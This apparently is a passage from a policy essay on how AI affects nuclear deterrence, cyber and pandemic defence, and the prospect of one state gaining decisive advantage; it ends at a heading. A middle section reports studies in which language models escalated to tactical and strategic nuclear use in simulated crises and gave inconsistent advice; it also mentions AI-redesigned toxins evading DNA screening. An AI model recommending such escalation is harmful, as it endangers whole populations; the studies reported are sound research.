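To defeat a submarine force, AI would have to find every submarine on patrol and track them all until the attack. It might do this by combining faint signals from sonar, instruments that measure a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that detects surface wakes.

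Seawater blocks radar and almost every other kind of electromagnetic signal, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the sea distorts it, and shipping adds more noise every year. Submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

The area to search is also enormous. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 50 million square kilometres of ocean, and a sensor can hear it from five kilometres away. Covering that area would take more than 600,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range by separating signal from noise better, it would still take about 160,000. The searching state would have to power the sensors, collect their data and replace them, and its rival could sabotage any near the rival's own coast.

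Countermeasures against submarine tracking can be cheap. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or send out drones that imitate one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who followed one decoy by mistake could lose dozens of cities. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

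The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that missile submarines can always stay hidden. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the Americans were good at tracking them, but says they never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land. Still, the episode shows that a state's submarines can be exposed for years, and that a rival able to track them has good reason to keep this secret.

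### Missiles on the road

Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is already suited to looking for them. Satellites and aircraft collect more images than analysts can examine, and software can learn to recognise the launchers from photographs, some taken at public parades in Beijing.

Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, it can move while the attacker's missile is on its way. In 30 minutes, a launcher on a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroyed launchers across 80 square kilometres, the attacker would need about 16 to be sure of hitting it. At twice the speed, the attacker would need 63. Hills and a shortage of roads would reduce these numbers, but the effect of speed explains why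 Winter-Levy counts faster driving as a serious countermeasure.

An attacker could avoid this problem by tracking the launcher throughout the missile's flight and correcting the missile's course. But Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally do not accept guidance signals from outside, partly because an enemy could use the same channel to corrupt them. To benefit from better tracking, the attacker would therefore have to either strike from closer range or make its own weapons easier to hack.

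Nets and dummy lorries cost very little compared with a missile, and four convincing decoys for each launcher would give the attacker five times as many targets. Safety is a more serious concern than expense, because lorries carrying nuclear missiles are more likely to crash if they drive faster and move more often.

### Orders that never arrive

A state could also attack the system its rival uses to detect an attack and pass on the order to retaliate, rather than the rival's missiles. The American system has more than 150 separate parts by Lalwani's count, and more than 250 according to an article from the Modern War Institute. These parts include satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so using AI to find them would help an attacker little.

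Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, and also the hardest to judge. AI agents are getting much better at breaking into ordinary networks, but nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and they use different software and radio frequencies as backups for each other. An intruder would have to remain undetected. It also couldn't test its program on the real network, because a failed test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The most likely benefit to the attacker is a delay in retaliation, which might give it time to destroy more missiles on the ground.

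A nuclear-armed country may retaliate even if its leaders can no longer give orders. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter so that its forces would retaliate even if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

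Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that if AI seems likely to disable their arsenals, more states will consider letting lower-ranking officers launch missiles, or setting missiles to fire unless someone regularly cancels the order. Neither measure would cost much money, but both would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

### Shooting down the survivors

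A perfect missile defence would make retaliation harmless however many missiles survived. It would have to detect the launches, follow hundreds of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them all within 30 minutes. AI could predict their paths more quickly. It could perhaps also distinguish warheads from decoys, but only if it was trained on good data about the decoys. Rivals can keep that data secret, or stage misleading missile tests to spoil it. Decoys also tend to cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

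Press takes missile defence more seriously. He says new radars on American ships are 35 times as sensitive as the old ones, which lets a few ships protect an area the size of a continent. His argument holds even if the shield is imperfect, as he expects it to be. A defence that can stop 30 warheads hardly matters against 400, but it could stop all 20 that survived a successful first strike. A government may therefore see its rival's shield as preparation for an attack.

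States that fear such a shield can go around it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and a state could smuggle bombs into a rival's territory much as Ukraine smuggled its drones into Russia.

### Which states should worry?

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to keep secure arsenals if they work at it, and weaker ones to struggle. Winter-Levy and Lalwani write mostly about the United States, Russia and China, so the two pairs disagree less than they seem to. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for those three countries, because an attacker would have to defeat very different kinds of weapon at the same time, without a rehearsal. But if a state has only 40 warheads, an attack that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves two, and even a modest defence might stop both.

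The same arithmetic creates a problem for Deudney, who wants states to stand down their nuclear forces. Lieber and Press point out that treaties which cut only nuclear weapons reduce the number of targets, while leaving states free to build more of the sensors, interceptors and accurate conventional missiles that threaten those targets. A treaty that made deep nuclear cuts would therefore have to limit these systems too, which would be hard because armies use many of them in conventional wars.

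Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could weaken nuclear deterrence even for great powers. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he suggests that AI-assisted research could make it practical for the leading state to design and deploy what it needed for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy accepts that deterrence depends on whether the leader improves faster than its rivals adapt. Rivals would notice if the leader filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing satellite images it already had, in which case they wouldn't know they needed to respond.

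The leading state would still have to trust its new advantage. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president who wrongly trusted the report and attacked would lose cities, and the only way to test it would be to start the war.

The victim, on the other hand, may react to an advantage that doesn't exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that beliefs about progress in AI affect the risks governments will take in adding it to nuclear systems. Press similarly warns that fear of a disarming strike leads to arms races, mutual distrust and forces on high alert. Suppose a government faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its rival will try to disarm it. It removes that danger completely by automating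 its missiles, but the automatic system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake, so the risk of nuclear war is now ten times higher.

### Minutes to decide

Even if every submarine stayed hidden, AI could also make nuclear war more likely by changing how leaders learn about an attack and make decisions. After a missile launch, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that better software could help, because the president probably has only a limited set of prepared options and the current system may struggle to produce new ones in time. This is reasonable. If software cut the time needed to analyse a warning from five minutes to one, the president would have four more minutes to think.

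Whether presidents get those minutes depends on what their rivals do. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) says the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to add AI to their command systems so that they can process information faster than their opponents. If both sides also use AI to attack faster, each will have less time than before. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement.

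A simple calculation shows why that tendency is dangerous. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a real attack, which the warning system always detects, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. About 99 per cent of alarms will then be false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, 91 per cent of alarms will still be false, but officers will have seen far fewer of them and may have learned to trust the system. They may then be less likely to doubt an alarm than Stanislav Petrov was in 1983, when he distrusted a much less reliable computer.

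A conventional war could escalate in a similar way. Drones that choose targets quickly might hit a radar or an air base that also serves nuclear forces, and the victim might conclude that the attacker was trying to disarm it. Kimball says India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, though India has denied hitting a nuclear site. Such attacks don't always escalate. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine's drones destroyed some of its bombers, but it still had its submarines and missiles, and time to see that the attack was over.

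### Simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

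At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear moves made the other side back down only 25 per cent of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back. It won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them.

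Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. Payne attributes the other two cases to the accident rule, which made GPT-5.2's already extreme moves worse, though some of his footnotes describe these outcomes as the model's own choices.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. Researchers from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

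The two results differ partly because Payne's counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games had about 31 moves each. If every move carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models and from Payne's design, in which players faced opponents who escalated, could lose territory and sometimes had a deadline.

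The benchmark's most useful finding for governments may be how inconsistent the answers were. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

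Neither study shows that AI would be more warlike than people, because neither put people through the same scenarios. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between America and China, but those models are now old and had no nuclear options. The models in Payne's games may also have played to win, as people do in board games, and 21 games are too few to support firm conclusions. He built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the deadlines' apparent effect. The benchmark avoids some of these problems, but its multiple-choice questions don't let models ask for more information or propose private talks, as real advisers can.

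No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both teams oppose the idea. The studies are more relevant to the staff who prepare a leader's options. An officer who asked a model for advice only once would get a confident answer and would not learn that asking again a minute later might have produced a different one.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves out Israel and North Korea. But the Modern War Institute article calls Russia's position ambiguous because of Perimeter and Poseidon.

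These promises don't define human control. The article cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who points out that they often don't make clear whether they cover the software that assesses warnings or recommends targets. A president who approved a launch because an AI system had reported an attack would have kept the promise, even if the system was wrong and there was no time to check.

Kimball wants the nuclear states to make a formal and ideally binding commitment, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. So far they have not even held sustained talks about what their promises mean in practice. Audits would also be harder than inspections of missiles, because a government could show inspectors one program and install another the same day.

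A rule that gave people more time would be easier to check. If states stored their warheads away from their missiles, nobody could launch them within minutes, whatever software they used. Deudney recommends something close to this. But warheads in a depot are much easier to destroy than warheads at sea, so states would accept such a rule only if they were confident that their rivals could not find and attack the depots first.

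## Can better defences keep anarchy tolerable?

Violence interdependence depends on how much harm attackers can do despite their victims' defences. Better protection can therefore reduce it without making states less independent. A strong enough defence works much like a scarcity of weapons, one of Deudney's two sources of security, because both limit the harm attackers can do.

Defensive acceleration is the strategy of speeding up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers. It is the main alternative to changing the world order, because it aims to keep violence interdependence below the intense grade without putting a government over states.

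### Why Buterin prefers defence to control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave the strategy its short name, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for decentralised and democratic as well as defensive. His examples include vaccines, air filters, secure operating systems, and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail.

Like Deudney, Buterin begins with geography. Switzerland can leave much of its power to cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He sees the opposite of good government on the Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds that where attack is easy, a period of general war is likely, followed by rule by the strongest. Mountains are not enough, since Afghanistan is also hard to conquer and its people have rarely been free. But free institutions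 plausibly survive more easily when neighbours can't readily attack them.

Buterin prefers defence to a central authority because he thinks AI could make tyranny permanent. Past despots could not be everywhere or watch everyone. Modern transport eased the first limit, and AI that interprets surveillance data could ease the second, leaving opponents nowhere to regroup. He therefore distrusts proposals for a single international body to build superintelligent AI, because he expects that body would become a minimal world government. In nine polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any one group monopolise it. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency developer tend to dislike central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

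In his later essay, Buterin argues that the centre is often the source of danger, and suggests that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic. The origin of Covid is still disputed, but the Soviet anthrax leak of 1979 is much better evidence for his point.

### Racing to patch software

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix (a patch), and get it onto every computer that runs the program. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts how many flaws each side finds, but the outcome also depends on how long these steps take.

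In March 2017 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a program called WannaCry used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The patch worked, but many organisations had not installed it.

Suppose that a company finds a flaw on day 0 and takes 14 days to write a patch. On office computers, half of the machines that still lack the patch install it every 10 days. Hospital and industrial equipment is slower, because engineers must test each change and can't switch the machines off whenever they like, so half install it every 200 days. If the attackers are ready on day t, the share of machines still exposed is

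exposed share = 0.5^((t − 14) / h)

where h is the time in which half the remaining machines install the patch. Before day 14, every machine is exposed.

| Situation | Attackers ready | Office computers exposed | Hospital and industrial equipment exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers need 30 days | Day 30 | 33% | 95% |
| AI cuts this to 5 days | Day 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Same AI, but attackers get it 60 days after defenders | Day 65 | 3% | 84% |

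The 14-day figure is Anthropic's reported average for serious flaws in open-source software, and the other numbers are assumptions. On these numbers, a two-month head start could protect offices very well but hospitals hardly at all. The slower equipment is also the most likely to hurt people if it fails, and defenders would need a head start of nearly three years to bring its exposed share down to 3 per cent.

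A patch can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. If this took them five days, they would be ready to attack on day 19, when 71 per cent of the office computers would still be exposed. They would not need the most advanced model either, because they could use the patch to locate the flaw. A head start therefore helps defenders much less if companies publish patches and leave users to install them when they choose.

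### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws (rated high or critical). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

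Anthropic also used the model to check more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real flaws and 62 per cent were serious.

Patching went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched only 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Another 827 had been confirmed, but Anthropic had not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

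In a comment under Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, one reader compares the 75 patches with all 23,019 possible flaws. That is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Even the 14 per cent of reported flaws patched so far probably understates the eventual result. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, many were still early in that period, and some patch flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic concedes that the low number also reflects a shortage of people to do the work.

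Companies that own their code can patch it faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer. For them, AI speeds up both finding and fixing flaws. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software.

These are Anthropic's own figures for its product, and they measure flaws rather than attacks prevented. Schneier, a security expert, also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, attackers may already have tools almost as good, and the head start is smaller than it looks. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. It claims a clear lead only in finding the most sophisticated flaws and turning them into working attacks.

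Any lead for defenders is likely to be short. OpenAI reported a model at the highest level on its own cyber scale in September, five months after Glasswing began. Attackers may have to wait longer for a model they can download and run without safeguards, but that wait will probably be shorter than the three years that slow equipment would need in the example above.

### Making epidemics harder to start

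Defenders against disease also have to move faster than the attack, but they have an advantage over software engineers because clean air and masks work against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified. Buterin wants countries to combine these protections with early detection, and then have a targeted vaccine available worldwide within a month of an outbreak's start.

The best large trial of masks took place in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the Covid pandemic. Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, and his colleagues gave out free masks in half the villages and encouraged people to wear them. Mask wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic cases fell by about 9 per cent. Among people over 60 in the villages that received surgical masks, cases fell by 35 per cent. Most people still went without masks, so masks could probably do more in an emergency. By crude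 extrapolation, cases would fall by about 30 per cent if everyone wore one.

Ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in the air. One kind of ultraviolet light, far-UVC, seems much safer for skin and eyes than older kinds, so people could stay in the room while it is on. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, it reduced the live bacteria in the air by about 98 per cent. Results in ordinary buildings may be much weaker. A trial of older ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, recorded 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents also met visitors and staff in rooms without lamps, which shows why cleaning the air in one room may do little to stop an epidemic.

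Several modest measures can still stop a disease when combined. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and masks, cleaner air and staying at home when ill each cut transmission by 30 per cent. Each person then infects 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.86 others, and the outbreak dies out. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, as with some of the most contagious diseases, the same measures reduce that only to 3.4, and the epidemic keeps growing. An attacker who could choose a disease's properties would prefer the more contagious kind.

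Surveillance gives these measures more time to work. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before it had paralysed anyone, and the health service offered a vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. No cases of paralysis followed. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days earlier means the response begins with an eighth as many infections. But the London scientists knew which virus to look for. To find an engineered one, laboratories would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and recognise that something in it was new and dangerous.

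Screening is meant to stop an attack before it starts. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them, but that an update then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. An attacker could still get around the update by finding a supplier who doesn't use it.

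Nobody has measured how well these defences would work together against a deliberate attack, but they don't have to be perfect to keep violence interdependence below the intense grade. The 1918 influenza killed millions of people without destroying any large state, so defences that held an engineered epidemic to that level would pass Deudney's test, though most people would still consider them a terrible failure.

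### Whom do the defences protect?

A missile shield or a secret vaccine can protect an aggressor from the consequences of its own attack. Nielsen thinks it is surprisingly hard to sort technologies into offensive and defensive, and notes that many nuclear states have described their weapons as defensive. Buterin concedes that some cases are ambiguous, but says the principle of favouring defensive technology still holds, just as freedom is still valuable even though people dispute what it means.

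His answer is reasonable for clear cases, but governments need a way to recognise them. One way is to ask what a state would lose by giving the defence to its rival, though this test is inferred here and not taken from either writer. Giving Russia an effective missile shield would make American retaliation less credible, whereas giving it better air filters would lose America nothing and might prevent an epidemic from reaching New York. The order in which states acquire weapons and defences also matters. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that a missile shield has different effects depending on whether it arrives before or after several countries have long-range missiles.

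Software patches mostly pass this test, because the same patch protects everyone who runs the program. Spies do lose the use of any flaw that gets patched, which gives them a reason to keep flaws secret. The American National Security Agency used the flaw behind WannaCry for years before Microsoft heard of it, and the flaw became public because someone leaked an attack tool the agency had developed. Project Glasswing creates a similar temptation. In May 2026 Anthropic knew of up to about 1,280 serious unfixed flaws in open-source software, and such a list would be as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer.

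Poor countries tend to receive new defences late. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a Covid vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. Glasswing began with some of the world's richest companies. About two months later it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. That is quick for a new programme, but it leaves out most of the world's states, and these essential services joined after the technology companies.

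Countries that adopt defences late also endanger those that adopt early. An epidemic can grow in an unprotected country and arrive abroad with thousands of travellers at once. Between rivals, uneven protection could be worse than none. A state that is nearly immune to an attack can threaten a vulnerable neighbour without fear of suffering the same harm, which creates pressure towards empire rather than a tolerable anarchy.

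Glasswing is also hard to reconcile with the decentralised half of Buterin's programme. One American company decides who receives the model, so a foreign government that needs it depends on the goodwill of that company and the US government. Releasing the model to everyone would end this dependence, but it would also weaken defence, at least during the patching race, because defenders would lose their head start.

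### Attacks that nobody can stop

Nielsen's most serious criticism of d/acc concerns "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow cheaply to cause a catastrophe. Instructions for making Bostrom's imagined bomb from a battery and glass would be one example. Nielsen thinks that if such recipes exist, d/acc is a good start but leaves out the main problem, which is how to avoid discovering them.

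He refined this in his 2024 essay by distinguishing recipes that a society can defend against from "dominant" ones, which defeat almost any defence. He cites mousepox, a virus that infects mice, as a real-world warning. Researchers accidentally made it much more lethal, and later work produced versions that killed even vaccinated animals. Nobody knows whether the same change would work in smallpox, but the research shows that altering a virus can make a vaccine fail.

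Nielsen thinks people will probably discover such recipes one day, but he doesn't argue for this in detail because he says he would have to convey a whole scientific culture to do so. He thinks people's views on the question depend largely on their training, with physicists and chemists more inclined than economists to expect hidden dangers in nature. He also accepts that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on the surrounding world, since a germ that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune. Buterin's strongest reply follows from this concession. Clean air and secure software may reduce some future recipes to minor incidents even if nobody has imagined those recipes yet, which a ban on specific recipes can't do. Preventing discoveries everywhere would also require the kind of worldwide surveillance that Buterin fears.

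This reply reduces the number of recipes to worry about but does nothing about the dominant ones. Nuclear weapons are far too hard to make to count as recipes, but they are already an example of an attack without an adequate defence. Buterin suggests a partial remedy, because he thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. Stored food and local power could therefore save a great many people, especially in countries that nobody had bombed. They could not save the cities, and a state that lost its fifty largest cities would probably stop functioning even if people in its villages had enough food.

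### Who chooses what to speed up?

Defences compete for money with profitable products and with weapons. Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it, so Nielsen asks how Buterin would change the market. Nielsen says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world might be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

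In 2024 he explained that markets do supply safety when harm is immediate and everyone can see who caused it. After several crashes, passengers stopped trusting the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, and rival companies learned to build safer aircraft. By contrast, the chemicals in old refrigerators damaged the ozone layer for decades before anybody understood the problem, and no customer could avoid the harm by choosing a different refrigerator. Governments had to end it through the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The chemical company DuPont supported the treaty, partly because it was well placed to sell the replacements.

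Buterin's 2025 essay offers a partial answer. He proposes funding public goods in new ways and making people legally liable for harm done with AI. Under one version, the owners of any equipment that an AI took over would share the liability, which would give companies a reason to secure their servers. Liability could work well inside a country with good courts, but it would do little about armies, which Buterin considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and which governments tend to exempt from their own rules.

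He also addressed the objection he had found most compelling in 2023, that powerful AI may arrive before anyone has built the defences. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The approvals would cover all such chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

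This proposal undermines the claim that defence is an alternative to changing the world order. States that gave three outside bodies the power to switch off their AI chips would accept a shared authority that none of them controlled, which Deudney would call co-binding. The authority would be narrow and, in Buterin's view, temporary, because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years. The great powers would still have to agree to it while each feared that the other would cheat.

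Most individual defences need much less agreement. A country can filter the air in its schools or patch the software in its power stations whatever its rivals do, and will usually be safer for it. The best argument for defensive acceleration under anarchy is that it relies on governments acting in their own interests. States need to agree when a defence works only if nearly everyone takes part, as with DNA screening, or when they have to slow something down so that defences can catch up.

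### How long could defences hold?

Software is the most promising case, because defenders only have to prevent long failures of essential services, not every intrusion. If AI writes and tests patches nearly as fast as it finds flaws, defenders could keep cyberattacks well below the intense grade as long as they get new models at least as early as attackers do. The greatest risk is over the next several years, while old equipment remains in use and maintainers work through the backlog of flaws. Manual controls and spare transformers would help most during that period, because they work even when a patch arrives too late.

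Drones should also stay below the threshold as long as they carry ordinary explosives and cheap interceptors remain available. Drones carrying a biological weapon would be as hard to defend against as the disease it spreads.

Defence against disease is less certain and will take longer. Cleaner buildings, wider surveillance and faster vaccines could probably keep a disease about as contagious as influenza from destroying a state. But countries would need a decade or more to put these defences in place widely, and AI may help attackers sooner. The defences also might not work against a pathogen designed to evade them. The case for relying on them is stronger if designing such a pathogen remains difficult even with AI, as the limited evidence so far suggests.

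Defences still cannot protect states against nuclear weapons, and a partial shield could make a war between nuclear states more likely. Defensive acceleration can therefore keep AI from adding a second or third source of intense violence interdependence, but it does not remove the one that nuclear weapons already create.

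## Could one state use AI to unify the world by force?

States would still have their nuclear weapons even if defences became stronger. Deudney thinks these weapons have closed off conquest, the traditional route out of anarchy. To unify the world by force, a state would need a far greater capacity for violence than everyone else, and in his 2016 interview Deudney said such imbalances were "not likely to re-emerge on the terrestrial Earth".

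He specified the Earth because he thinks building large structures in orbit could lead to a world government, possibly a very hierarchical one. So he accepts that a new technology could reopen the route, and several writers think AI could.

### From a lead to world rule

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. The owner could use it to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world democracy would count as a singleton, and so might Deudney's union if it could reliably enforce its rules. But a singleton created by conquest would be a hierarchy, at least to begin with.

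For AI to give one state this kind of power, five things would have to happen:

1. The state gets ahead of its rivals in AI.
2. It uses AI to speed up AI research, so its lead grows.
3. It turns the lead into much better weapons.
4. It finds a way to prevent or survive nuclear retaliation.
5. Other states submit, and keep obeying.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as America's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and could probably overcome even nuclear deterrence. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to build superintelligence first.

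The five steps aren't independent, because a huge lead in AI would make all the later ones easier. The chance of completing all five therefore depends heavily on how far ahead one state could get. If the steps were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 3 per cent.

### How far ahead could one state get?

American companies have the best models, but Chinese companies are not far behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability with 58 points in late September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claims 46.3 for its best model, which anyone can download. These scores don't show how many months behind the Chinese companies are, and they may have stronger unreleased models.

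The lead also belongs to companies rather than to the American government. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, presents differing views on how dangerous a race for such a lead would be. In it, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China's leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use a breakthrough made by a private laboratory. They might let the Americans make the breakthrough first, steal the results, and try to put them to use faster.

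Fast progress alone doesn't widen a state's lead in AI. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months in two rival states. If one state is six months ahead, its AI can always complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. That ratio grows only if the leader's research speeds up before its rival's does.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how this might happen in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They imagine an AI that matches a leading AI researcher but works a hundred times faster. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation of AI without human help. They call this process an intelligence recursion, and point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

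Suppose AI makes one state's progress ten times faster, and its rival gets the same speedup six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in five years. If both states then advance at the faster rate, the rival still matches each of the leader's advances six months late, but a six-month lead now means a gap in abilities ten times larger than before. The rival could shorten the delay by stealing the leader's models.

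AI is already doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Independent evidence is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who originally studied the questions rejected both results.

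If AI were already speeding up AI research a lot, progress should be getting faster. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The top score on the index rose by 17 points between August 2025 and September 2026, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since 2024. AI may be doing more of the research while new advances get harder to find, so that the rate of progress stays about the same. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That may be true, but so far there is no sign in this index or in the gap between companies that any one of them is pulling ahead of the rest.

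### From ideas to armies

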